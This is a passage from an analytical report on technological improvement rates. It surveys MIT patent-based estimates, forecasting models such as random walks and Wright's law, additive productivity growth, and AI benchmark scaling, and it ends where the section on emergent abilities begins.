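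Something similar seems to have happened in the training of language models, the AI systems that produce text. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the sources of this gain by removing improvements from small models and measuring how much more computing the models then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the individual improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two, and their value barely depended on the size of the model.

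The main exception was the switch to the Transformer, the design introduced in 2017 on which current language models are based. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. In the experiments, a modern Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as an LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at the computing budgets of 2017, and that an early form of Transformer would have had a 352-fold advantage at the far larger budgets of 2023. They could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold by 2023, and this switch made up 72% of it on a logarithmic scale.

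They conclude that progress was more "punctuated" than smooth exponential trends suggest. A yearly chart of training efficiency could still rise steadily, because spending on computing rose steadily and the same invention gave a larger efficiency gain as spending grew. The measured rate also depends on which model is the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later refinement becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer of the same size, it is always twice as efficient, so its growth rate is zero.

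The evidence for the Transformer's growing advantage comes from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The 352-fold figure extrapolates those results over several powers of ten in computing, so a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test in their experiments, may explain part of the remaining gap of about 6.5-fold between their total and the earlier estimate.

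## Comparing improvement rates across technologies

A technology that advances in steps still has an average rate of improvement, which can be compared with the rates of technologies measured in different units. For example, batteries whose energy storage per kilogram grows 7% a year are improving more slowly than hard disks whose data capacity grows by over a third a year. Christopher Magee and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have compiled such rates for 30 technologies and used patents to estimate them for nearly all the rest.

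### One rate per technology

Benson and Magee (2015), in *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, describe the performance of a technology with the equation

*q* = *q*₀ × *e*^(*k*(*t* − *t*₀)).

Here *q* is performance in year *t*, *q*₀ is performance in a reference year *t*₀, and *k* is the logarithmic growth rate, taken from the straight line that best fits the points on a logarithmic chart.

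Improvement rates can be compared only if the metrics are of a similar kind. In 2006 and 2008, Koh and Magee proposed tracking functions, such as storing information or converting energy, instead of particular devices. Later work usually divides the function by something buyers want to save, such as money, mass or volume, which keeps a machine from looking better just because it is bigger. The metric is watts per dollar for solar panels and watt-hours per kilogram for batteries.

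The MIT researchers later narrowed the unit of comparison to the "domain", a set of products that perform one function using the same body of knowledge. Batteries, capacitors and flywheels all store energy, but they are three domains because they rely on different science. This choice hides some jumps. The jump from chemical to nuclear explosives, for example, would fall between two domains and appear in neither curve.

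### From corn to optical fibre

Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, fitted exponential trends to 28 technology domains and found a good fit in every one. They used more than 70 metrics, and the improvement rates ranged from about 3% to 65% a year. Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, added magnetic materials and hybrid corn. The table shows 14 of their 30 domains.

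| Technology | Metric | Years covered (data points) | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical telecommunications | Bandwidth × distance per dollar | 1988–2002 (13) | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Wireless telecommunications | Data per second | 1970–2009 (15) | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| MRI scanners | Resolution per second per dollar | 1980–2006 (6) | 0.48 | 1.5 years |
| CT scanners | Resolution per unit of scan time | 1971–2006 (13) | 0.37 | 1.9 years |
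| Processor chips | Transistors per chip | 1972–2006 (12) | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| Computing | Computations per second | 1943–2007 (19) | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| Magnetic storage | Data per unit of volume | 1970–2003 (23) | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| Genome sequencing | Base pairs per dollar | 1970–2004 (7) | 0.29 | 2.4 years |
| Passenger aircraft | Passengers × speed | 1926–75 (12) | 0.12 | 5.7 years |
| Solar panels | Watts per dollar | 1968–2009 (35) | 0.095 | 7.3 years |
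| Batteries | Energy per kilogram | 1970–2004 (13) | 0.07 | 9.9 years |
| Combustion engines | Power per kilogram | 1896–2002 (24) | 0.057 | 12 years |
| Electric motors | Power per kilogram | 1881–1993 (11) | 0.031 | 22 years |
| Hybrid corn | Yield per acre | 1996–2015 (20) | 0.012 | 58 years |

The MIT papers report *k* as a percentage, which makes fast technologies look slower than they are. Optical telecommunications is listed at 65% a year, but a logarithmic rate of 0.65 means performance grows by 92% a year.

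The median of the 30 rates is about 0.15, a doubling every 4.7 years. No domain falls between 0.16 and 0.24. Most of the information technologies are above that gap, along with medical scanners, genome sequencing, LEDs and 3D printing. Every technology for storing, generating or transmitting energy is below it, including batteries, engines, motors and wind turbines. Scanners depend heavily on computing and improve about as fast as chips do, while patent data suggest a much lower rate for drugs, so medical technology should not be treated as one category in forecasts.

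A technology's exact place in the ranking depends on its metric. Computing ranks ninth of the 30, at 0.33 a year, when measured in computations per second, not adjusted for price. Nordhaus's measure of computing cost fell by 0.51 a year between 1969 and 2005, which would rank second. At least four other metrics are also not divided by cost, mass or volume. LEDs improved at a rate of 0.36 in light per lamp, while incandescent bulbs improved at 0.045 in light per dollar, so part of the eightfold difference may come from making bigger LED lamps.

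Metrics that combine several qualities also tend to rise faster, because their logarithmic rates add up. The 3D printing metric multiplies speed by build volume and divides by layer thickness, machine size and cost. If each of these five improved at a logarithmic rate of only 0.075 a year, the combined rate would be 0.375, almost exactly the 0.376 that Triulzi and Magee report. The battery metric measures only energy per kilogram, although buyers also care about price and lifespan.

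### Estimating rates from patents

The 30 domains cover less than 15% of US patents. Software and clinical medicine, among other large fields, have hardly any long performance series. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, fill the gap with patent citations, in five steps:

1. They take 5.08 million US patents from 1976 to mid-2015, each of which has at least one class in the US classification system and one in the international system.
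2. They pair every US class with every international class and count the patents in both. The two classes for combustion engines share 20,575 patents. Image projectors and electrical switchboards share two, fewer than the nine that chance alone would produce, so they discard that pair.
3. They assign each patent to the largest overlap it belongs to and keep overlaps with at least 100 patents. This leaves 1,757 domains, which contain 97% of the patents.
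4. They calculate each patent's centrality, which reflects how often it lies on a chain of citations connecting other patents, three years after it was granted. They compare the result with 1,000 randomly rewired versions of the citation network and rank the patent from 0 to 1 against others of the same year.
5. They average the centrality of all the patents in a domain and convert the average, *X*, into an improvement rate.

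The conversion formula is

*k* = *e*^(6.217*X* − 4.974) × *e*^(*σ*²/2).

The two coefficients come from a regression on the 30 measured technologies, and the last factor corrects for fitting the regression to logarithms. Each additional 0.1 of average centrality multiplies the estimated rate by about 1.9. The reasoning is that central patents connect many lines of invention, so inventors in a domain full of them can draw more on progress elsewhere.

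Most technologies improve slowly. The average estimated rate is 19% a year, but more than 60% of technology domains are below 12.5% and about 83% are below 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11%, exceed the 36.5% that Singh and colleagues give for integrated circuits. The 20 fastest all involve software, and the 20 slowest include candles, handles, hammocks and clothes hangers. The largest group of drug patents has an estimated rate of 7%.

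Improvement rates range from 1.9% for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 228.8% for computer network management. In the final version of the study, according to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, they range from 2% to 216%, and a different software domain is the fastest. The ranking of the fastest technologies evidently depends on details of the method.

Average centrality has a correlation of 0.8 with the logarithm of the measured rate, so it accounts for about two thirds of the variation. That is impressive for a method that uses no performance data on the technology in question, but individual estimates can be far off. In Triulzi and Magee's table, which uses a close variant of the formula, about half of the estimates are within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate. Nine of the 30 are off by more than a factor of two, even though the regression was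 fitted to these same technologies. The estimate for computing is 1.02 a year, three times the measured rate, while the estimate for genome sequencing is 0.12, less than half the measured rate.

The highest estimates are the least reliable. Read as a logarithmic rate, 228.8% means that network management improves nearly tenfold every year. The formula gives such a rate only when average centrality is about 0.9. Among the measured technologies, computing has the highest centrality, at 0.76, and the method overestimates its rate even there. No performance series confirms rates anywhere near 228.8%, though software may well improve faster than most hardware.

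The estimates also only cover the period up to 2015, when the US patent office stopped maintaining one of the two classification systems that the method needs. Later work has applied patent citations to narrower fields. A 2024 paper by Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee, listed in the economics research index RePEc, uses the citation network to measure progress in branches of AI.

### Whether the rates are constant

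Singh and colleagues treat *k* as constant over time, "at least to a good approximation". The main evidence is that straight lines fit the logarithmic charts well. R², the usual measure of fit, is the share of the variation that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0.73 to 0.99 across the 30 technologies. But when a metric has grown thousands of times over, almost any rising line accounts for most of the variation, so R² can be high even when the growth rate changes a lot.

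Triulzi and Magee, for example, report a rate of 0.32 for magnetic storage from 1970 to 2003, with an R² of 0.88. The growth rates of disk density described earlier (25% a year from 1971 to 1991, 60% until 1997 and 100% until 2003) are enough to reconstruct a yearly series for almost the same period. The table shows the slopes of lines fitted to that series and to the same series extended with the recorded densities for 2008 and 2025.

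| Years fitted | Logarithmic rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1971–2003 | 0.32 | 2.1 years |
| First half, 1971–87 | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| Second half, 1987–2003 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| 2008–25 | 0.10 | 6.8 years |
| 1971–2025 | 0.32 | 2.1 years |

The growth rate more than doubled from the first half to the second, yet a single line through both has an R² of 0.94. By 2003 the density was seven times the line's value. Adding the years to 2025, when growth slowed sharply, leaves the fitted rate at 0.32 and raises R² to 0.96, because the slow years at the end balance the slow years at the beginning. The reconstruction is smoother than real measurements would be, and it uses data per square inch instead of per unit of volume. Even so, a reader who saw only the fitted rate and R² would not know that growth had sped up threefold and then nearly stopped.

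Computer simulations in Basnet and Magee's *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) had a similar result. In two of their nine scenarios, the supply of new ideas repeatedly ran out and progress stalled until a scientific advance restarted it. An exponential still fitted these two histories with R² values of 0.96 and 0.94.

Long plateaus are easy to find in real data too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) identifies 18 of them in 11 series. The plateaus lasted 21 years on average, and the periods of progress in the same series lasted 20. AI Impacts picked out the plateaus by eye and was collecting examples, so the list can't show how common plateaus are. Several of the metrics, such as the altitude record for crewed flight, also measure extremes that few buyers pay for. But the list includes the efficiency of steam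 power plants, which stalled three times between 1920 and 1970, and efficiency is the kind of metric that the MIT approach favours.

The MIT method can miss a plateau at the end of a series because it fits the line only to record-breaking points. If a technology doubles every two years for 20 years and then stops improving for another 20, the second period has no records, so the fitted rate is still 0.35 a year, with a perfect R². A plateau in the middle of a series lowers the slope once a new record appears. The superconductor series ends in 1995 and has a rate of 0.095, but AI Impacts counts the record temperature as essentially flat for 27 years from 1988.

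The evidence against one kind of slowdown is better. If competition between firms drives improvement, progress should be fastest when a product is new and slow down as the market settles. Woo and Magee (2017) tested this in *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion*, using 18 products, including cars, home appliances and medical scanners. The underlying technologies did not improve more slowly in the later stages of adoption, even though the products were spreading more slowly by then. With only 18 products, all of which reached more than half of their market, the test could have missed a moderate slowdown.

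### What the data leave out

The MIT researchers collected long series wherever they could find them, which favours technologies whose makers or users already tracked progress. Benson and Magee checked whether their choice of domains had affected their patent results by splitting the 28 domains into random halves ten times. The strongest correlation, between improvement rates and early citations, barely changed. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on any single domain, but every half came from the same 28, so the test can't reveal a bias they all share.

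Survival bias probably makes the measured rates overstate how fast a newly invented technology will improve, because technologies that stall early and disappear from the market seldom leave decades of performance data. The patent method reduces this bias, because a domain needs only 100 patents to be included, whether or not its products succeeded. But its formula still comes from technologies that lasted long enough to be measured.

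Using the best products instead of typical ones is less of a problem when comparing rates than when comparing levels. If the typical battery is always five years behind the best one, both improve at the same rate. The rates differ only when the lag changes, for instance when a new method stays limited to a few expensive machines.

Start and end dates can matter more. The genome series has a rate of 0.29, but it stops in 2004, just before the rapid fall in costs that began in 2008. In the official US cost data for 2001–22, the average rate is about twice as high. The aircraft series, by contrast, ends in 1975, so it leaves out the decades in which airliners have not become any faster. To match the patents, Triulzi and Magee used data from after 1976 where the series were long enough, so the fitted rates for some older technologies don't describe their whole history.

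The metrics also leave out some improvements in quality. Passengers multiplied by speed, for example, doesn't measure fuel efficiency or safety, so an airliner that burned half as much fuel as an earlier one of the same size and speed would score no higher.

### Why some technologies improve faster

Basnet and Magee trace the differences to the design of the products. In their model, inventors in every field draw on a common pool of ideas, which grows exponentially because existing ideas combine into new ones. The improvement rate of a particular technology is then

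*k* = *K* × *A*/*d*,

where *K* is the growth rate of the pool, *A* measures how strongly performance responds to changes in size, and *d* measures how much the parts of the product depend on one another.

The number *d* is how many parts a change to one part affects, including the part itself. An idea that improves one part is useful only if the whole product gets better, and that becomes less likely as more parts are affected. Doubling the number of successful improvements takes twice as many ideas if *d* is 1 and eight times as many if *d* is 3. Machines that carry power tend to have a high *d* because their parts must be matched to one another and often do several jobs at once, and because the machines must cope with side effects such as waste heat. Designers of chips and software can more easily divide the work into modules and improve each separately.

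Physics determines the value of *A*. When the features on a chip shrink, signals travel shorter distances and more transistors fit into the same space, so the computing per second in a given volume rises with the cube of the reduction factor. Features that are 10% smaller give 37% more computing. A larger combustion engine loses relatively less heat through its surface, but making it 10% larger raises its power per unit of volume by at most 10%. *A* is therefore about 3 for computing and at most 1 for engines.

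With invented values of *d*, 1 for computing and 2 for engines, the model would predict that computing improves about six times as fast as engines, which is roughly the gap between their measured rates. Because the model can fit almost any pair of rates when *d* is chosen freely, a real test would need independent measurements of *d* for many technologies. The finding that software domains improve fastest fits the model, but it is based on estimates from patents, not measured performance.

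The MIT researchers found little evidence that some fields improve faster because they receive more money and effort. They used the number of patents as a stand-in for effort. Across the 28 measured domains, patent counts had a correlation of 0.33 with the improvement rate, which could be due to chance. Across the 1,757 estimated domains, patent counts explained about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the centrality measure already removes some of the effect of a field's size.

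Benson and Magee were also surprised to find no significant link between improvement rates and how often a domain's patents cited scientific papers. The best predictor was the average number of citations a patent received in its first three years, with a correlation of 0.76. As they point out, citations don't cause progress. A field may attract early citations because it is already improving quickly.

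Effort and time are hard to separate as predictors of performance because effort usually grows over time. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g* and performance at a rate *k*, performance is proportional to production raised to the power *k*/*g*, so a law based on production and a law based on time fit the data equally well. To separate the two, Magee and colleagues used patents as the measure of effort. They found that performance still grew exponentially in domains where the number of patents did not, and concluded that time is the better predictor when a technology passes through many designs.

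Patents are a rough proxy for effort, and a large, sudden change in production is a sharper test. Output of military equipment surged during the Second World War, and Singh and colleagues cite a study of that period in which growing production experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. If that result holds more widely, a fitted yearly rate partly reflects how fast production was growing, and it could change if that growth speeds up or slows down.

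## Forecasting from past rates, and how large the errors are

A past rate of improvement is useful for forecasting only if people know how far off such forecasts tend to be. A high R² doesn't show this, and the Step And Wait model was tested over only five years. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) built a simpler model and tested it up to 20 years ahead. They made thousands of forecasts of the costs of 53 technologies, starting from hundreds of points in the past, and used the errors to put ranges around new forecasts.

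### A trend with lasting shocks

In the model, the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, *y*, changes each year by a constant amount plus a random shock:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ.

The constant *μ*, called the drift, is the logarithmic growth rate, which is negative when cost falls. The shocks *n*ₜ follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of *K*. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift. The more common method fits a straight line to all the data:

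*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + *μt* + *e*ₜ.

A deviation *e*ₜ from the fitted line affects only one year's cost, whereas a shock in the random walk shifts every later cost, because each year starts from the previous year's cost.

To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend it at the average rate of the past *m* years. The expected squared error, in logarithms, is

*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*).

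The *τ* term comes from new shocks, which accumulate. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. The two terms are equal when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. If *K* is 0.10 and *m* is 10, the typical error is a factor of 1.11 after one year, 1.6 after ten years and 2.2 after 20.

Fast-improving technologies also have larger shocks. Across the 53 technologies, *K* was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, so a rate of 0.10 goes with shocks of about 0.10 and a rate of 0.50 with shocks of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond had no prior reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid progress amplifies fluctuations.

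### Forecasting the past

For the test, Farmer and Lafond used only the latest five yearly changes to make each forecast. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead, which they compared with what had actually happened. The average squared error was about twice what the model predicted. To close the gap, they let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *μ* + *v*ₜ + *θv*ₜ₋₁.

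Here *v*ₜ is the new shock and *θ* is the share that carries over. Farmer and Lafond chose a *θ* of 0.63 to fit the real errors, and the predicted errors then matched them well at nearly every horizon. Estimates from the individual cost series averaged only about 0.25, which is too low to explain the errors. Some of the carry-over may also be an artefact, because many of the figures are yearly averages, which spread a sudden change over two years.

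Forecasts were more accurate when they used longer histories, at least up to 16 years of past changes. If improvement rates often changed, older data would make forecasts worse, so this is evidence that the rates are fairly stable over a decade or two. Costs occasionally broke from their trends, and the measured errors include those cases. Forecasts more than about a decade ahead tended to overestimate progress, although few series were long enough to test this.

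The test probably makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole records, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to leave out. The sample is also uneven, since more than half of the series are for chemicals and a single 79-year series on US milk production supplies about a fifth of the forecasts. But giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much.

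### Solar panels to 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, about 1/2,330 of their 1956 cost after adjusting for inflation. They used 33 yearly changes, with an average fall of 0.10 a year, shocks of 0.15 and a carry-over of 0.63. The table gives the resulting forecasts in 2013 dollars.

| Year | Middle forecast | 95% range | Chance of a price above $0.82 |
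|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–1.00 | 26% |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 | 14% |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | 8% |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | 5% |

By 2030 the top of the range is more than 50 times the bottom. The forecast is still informative, because it implies that a large fall in price is very likely. The top of the range barely moves after 2018 because growing uncertainty roughly offsets the falling trend. The later paper on Wright's law described below used a carry-over of only 0.23 for the same kind of forecast, which makes the ranges about 13% narrower on a logarithmic scale.

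The same method can estimate when one technology will become cheaper than another. If a competitor cost a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and did not improve, solar would have an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years ((ln 3)/0.10). The forecast covers only the panels, but the price of solar electricity also depends on storage and installation, and installation costs had fallen more slowly.

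### What each method does after a jump

In a random walk, a jump is a very large shock. Suppose a technology's cost starts at $100 and falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.10 a year. In year 10, a new process cuts the cost to a third of its expected level, so it drops from $40.70 in year 9 to $12.30. The table shows what each method predicts from these 11 data points, along with two possible futures.

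| Year | Random-walk forecast | Fitted-line forecast | Actual cost if the drop lasts | Actual cost if the drop was an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | $9.90 | $22.30 | $11.10 | $33.30 |
| 15 | $4.30 | $12.30 | $7.40 | $22.30 |
| 20 | $1.50 | $5.80 | $4.50 | $13.50 |

The fitted line puts the cost at $22.30 in year 11, almost double the latest figure, because it treats most of the drop as temporary and returns part of the way to the old path. The random walk continues from $12.30. Its forecast for year 11 is much closer if the drop lasts, while the line's is closer if the figure for year 10 was a measurement error.

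The random walk, however, counts the drop as part of the normal pace of progress, which raises its estimate of the yearly fall from 0.10 to 0.21. By year 20 its forecast is only a third of the actual cost, and the fitted line is more accurate. A forecaster who recognised the drop as a one-off could keep the new level and go back to the old rate, but a single data point isn't enough to tell a jump from a kink.

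The jump also raises the random walk's estimated shock size to 0.35, which widens the typical error ten years ahead to a factor of 4.7. The actual cost is well within that range. Genome sequencing, one of the 53 technologies, is a real example. Its average fall was 0.84 a year and its shocks were 0.83, so the 21-fold drop in the year to October 2008 was less than three standard deviations from the average. But the shock estimate is that large only because it includes this drop, and a forecaster in 2007 would have estimated much smaller shocks.

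With *θ* at 0.63, the carry-over means that an unexpected threefold drop in cost should lead, on average, to a further unexpected twofold drop the following year. This resembles Grace's observation that jumps and changes in growth rate often come together. But *θ* describes hundreds of mostly ordinary fluctuations, and nobody has shown that it applies to jumps.

### Rare jumps and the bell curve

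A normal distribution makes very large shocks almost impossible, so Farmer and Lafond checked whether a distribution with heavier tails, meaning more frequent extreme values, would explain their forecast errors better. They found little evidence that it would. In simulations, heavier tails mainly increased the errors of short forecasts, whereas the real errors were larger than the basic model predicted at all horizons. Even with the carry-over included, though, the model slightly underestimated the errors one and two years ahead, where heavier tails would have the most effect.

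We can learn little about rare jumps from this test. Suppose a technology improves by 0.02 a year, with yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.035, as the pattern above implies. A jump equal to ten years of improvement is a shock of 0.20, or 5.7 standard deviations. If shocks are normally distributed, one that large should happen about once in 150 million years. With the heaviest-tailed distribution that Farmer and Lafond simulated (Student's *t* with three degrees of freedom), scaled to the same standard deviation, it should happen about once in 900 years. Yet over ten or 20 years, the two distributions produce nearly the same forecast errors.

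The 53 series together cover about 1,000 years, so they could easily contain no such jump even if the heavy-tailed version were right. In its own set of trends, AI Impacts found robust jumps equal to more than 100 years of progress at the earlier pace. They occurred at a rate of 0.1% a year per trend, far more often than normally distributed shocks would produce. However, its researchers had looked for trends with jumps, and most of the jumps they found were in product features, not costs. Still, the model's 95% ranges are much better supported than any estimate it gives for a one-in-a-thousand event.

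### Moore's law against Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's model is a version of Moore's law in the general sense, in which cost depends only on time, whereas under Wright's law cost depends on cumulative production. Nagy and colleagues compared how well the two laws forecast in 2013, in a follow-up to their study of superexponential trends. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their conclusion that Wright's law forecast best, "but Moore's law is not far behind". Nagy and colleagues used fitted lines, and Farmer and Lafond point out that the resulting short-term forecasts were less accurate on average than those of the random walk.

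Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the contest with lasting shocks and 51 technologies. Their version of Wright's law is

*y*ₜ − *y*ₜ₋₁ = *ω*(*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁) + shock,

where *x* is the natural logarithm of cumulative production and *ω* measures how strongly cost responds to it. They gave Wright's law a considerable advantage by telling it how much each industry would go on to produce. It still did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two usually erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Lafond and colleagues note that an earlier study, by Alberth in 2008, had found Wright's law vastly superior.

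When cumulative production grows exponentially, the two laws coincide, and the drift is *ω* times the growth rate of cumulative production. For solar panels, *ω* is −0.380, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. Cumulative production grew at 0.318 a year, doubling about every 2.2 years. Multiplying −0.380 by 0.318 gives a drift of −0.121, which matches the measured annual fall in cost.

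Production itself is often erratic, but cumulative production is much smoother. If an industry grows by 10% a year, its past output adds up to about ten times one year's output. A year in which production is 20% below plan therefore reduces the growth of the total only from 10% to 8%. Lafond and colleagues derived a general formula for this smoothing:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in production × tanh(*g*/2),

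where *g* is the average logarithmic growth rate of production. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is close to *g*/2 when *g* is small. At *g* = 0.10, cumulative production fluctuates only about 22% as much as production.

The evidence is mixed even for technologies with erratic production, where the two laws should be easier to tell apart. Lafond and colleagues report how much of the yearly change in cost each law leaves unexplained. Among the five technologies with the most erratic cumulative production, Wright's law is clearly better only for titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal. It is about equal for magnesium and slightly worse for laser diodes, wind turbines and polystyrene. The cumulative production figures are also uncertain, because the researchers had to estimate how much each industry had made before its records began.

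The choice of law matters most when production growth is about to change. Suppose the growth of cumulative solar production halved, to 0.159 a year. Wright's law would then predict that panels would cost 55% as much after ten years as they did at the start, while Moore's law would still predict 30%. A government that wants to know whether subsidies will make a technology cheaper needs something like Wright's law, but the law is useful for this only if production causes the fall in cost. The past correlation can't establish that, since falling prices also increase demand and therefore production. The wartime evidence described earlier suggests that production and time both matter.

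Forecasting cost at a given date with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production. Research seems to be moving toward making such forecasts. Lafond's review of a decade of research on technology forecasting, *Forecasting Technological Progress* (2025), cites unfinished studies of whether technologies spread in predictable ways and whether they are spreading faster.

### Constant percentages or constant amounts

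All these models assume that a technology improves by a roughly constant percentage a year, if not with time then with each doubling of production. Some of the trends discussed earlier, such as steamship speeds, fit constant amounts better. The economist Thomas Philippon argues that the same is true of productivity in whole economies. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, studies total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He compares two models of its level, *A*:

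exponential: *A*ₜ₊τ = *A*ₜ × *e*^(*gτ*),

additive: *A*ₜ₊τ = *A*ₜ + *bτ*.

Philippon finds that US productivity, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.025 every year since. That was growth of 2.5% at first, but only 1.25% by 1987, when the level had reached 2, and 1% by 2007. On an ordinary axis, this history is a straight line. On a logarithmic axis it keeps flattening, and an economist who expects a straight line sees a slowdown that needs explaining. Adding 0.025 a year brings the level to 2.8 by 2019, while steady growth of 2.5% would have brought it to almost 6.

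The two models take time to tell apart because they start out almost identical. After *t* years the gap between them is about (*gt*)²/2, as a share of the starting level. In Philippon's example, growth is 2% a year and measurement errors are 1%, so the gap reaches two standard errors when (0.02*t*)²/2 = 0.02, which takes ten years. It takes longer with real data, because the trend is unknown and may change.

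Philippon first estimated both models on data for 1947–83 and extended them to 2019. The additive model stayed close to actual productivity, while the exponential model's forecasts were too high. He then made repeated forecasts from updated trends. The typical error ten years ahead was 4.5% for the additive model and 5.9% for the exponential one, rising to 6.3% and 10% at twenty years.

To see whether chance could explain this, he simulated 5,000 histories with exponential growth. The additive model did better by more than 1.5 percentage points in only 2% of them, or 4% of those in which growth happened to slow down. The actual margin at ten years was 1.6 points with one way of updating the trend but just under 1.4 with the other, so the result is close to the threshold. The simulations also kept the underlying growth rate constant. An exponential trend whose growth rate changed, for example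 through a lasting slowdown in the 1970s, would look additive more often.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, address this by letting the trend in both models drift from year to year. They use US data from 1890 to 2022, excluding the war years 1942–46, and judge the models by their ten-year forecasts. They start with 90% confidence in the exponential model but are nearly certain of the additive one by the end of the period. The additive model's typical error is about a third smaller than the exponential model's. The result holds when they allow two sudden changes in each trend, or re-estimate the models each year from past data alone.

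The additive history still has a large kink around 1930, when the yearly gain began to rise from about 0.02 to about 0.07 (with productivity in 1890 set at 1). Because of this kink, data up to 1960 cannot distinguish between the additive and exponential models. Jones and colleagues say that the economist Robert Solow, whose work in the 1950s established the exponential assumption, made a reasonable choice given the data he had.

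The additive model also had smaller errors in ten-year forecasts for 22 of 23 countries, and in the median country they were 44% smaller. The paper's text gives Ireland as the exception, but its table of errors shows Greece. Productivity in Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles. The evidence for China is ambiguous. A later version by Jones and colleagues makes a narrower claim, calling US growth "conditionally additive" and saying only that the international data are consistent with the additive model.

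The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology and industry, finds the evidence for the twentieth century compelling but objects that a single straight line fails over longer periods, when output has grown even faster than exponentially. Philippon instead uses a chain of straight lines that get steeper around 1650, 1830 and 1930, changes he plausibly links to industrial revolutions and the spread of electricity. But a chain with enough steeper segments can imitate an exponential curve, and the model doesn't predict when the next segment will begin. The slope can also fall. An earlier version of *Additive Growth* found that euro-area productivity growth had slowed since the late 1990s, even by the additive standard.

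The additive result also depends on the measure of productivity. As productivity, *A*, rises, firms invest in more capital for each worker. In Philippon's model, output per hour is therefore proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − *α*)), where *α* is capital's share of income. If that share is a third, output per hour is proportional to *A*^1.5. When *A* goes from 1 to 2 and then to 3, output per hour goes from 1 to 2.8 and then to 5.2, so the gains get larger even though percentage growth slows. An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis for either measure, but an additive trend is straight on an ordinary axis for only one of them.

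The whole economy can grow slowly while particular technologies improve exponentially. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate in preliminary work that the productivity of capital, such as machines, has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than all other productivity. They argue that weak links, the tasks that improve slowly, hold back overall growth. Suppose a product takes one hour of computing and one hour of manual work. If computing speed doubles every two years and manual work never gets faster, output per hour rises by a third in the first two years and by a fifth in the next two, and it can never more than double. On a logarithmic chart, computing speed is a straight line, while output per hour soon levels off.

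## AI capability curves from 2019 to 2026

The ability of an AI model has no natural unit like the price per watt of solar panels, so researchers have had to construct measures of it. The main ones are the length of the tasks a model can complete, an index that combines many tests, and how well a model predicts text. Models have improved on all three since 2022, but the measures differ on when progress sped up and by how much.

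### Why percentage scores need transforming

Most AI tests, known as benchmarks, give a percentage score. No score can exceed 100%, so the curve has to level off even if models keep improving at the same pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe this with an S-shaped function:

score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how steeply the score rises with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Suppose *a* is 1 and capability rises by one unit a year. Over eight years the score goes from 2% to 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. A chart of these scores has a slow start, a sudden rise and a plateau, even though capability grew at a constant rate.

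A logarithmic axis straightens only the beginning of this curve, where the score grows about 2.5-fold a year. It flattens the end even more than a linear axis does, because going from 88% to 95% is a relative gain of only 8%. The logarithm of the odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], straightens the whole curve, rising by exactly one unit every year. Elo ratings in chess also use a log-odds scale.

### Emergent abilities

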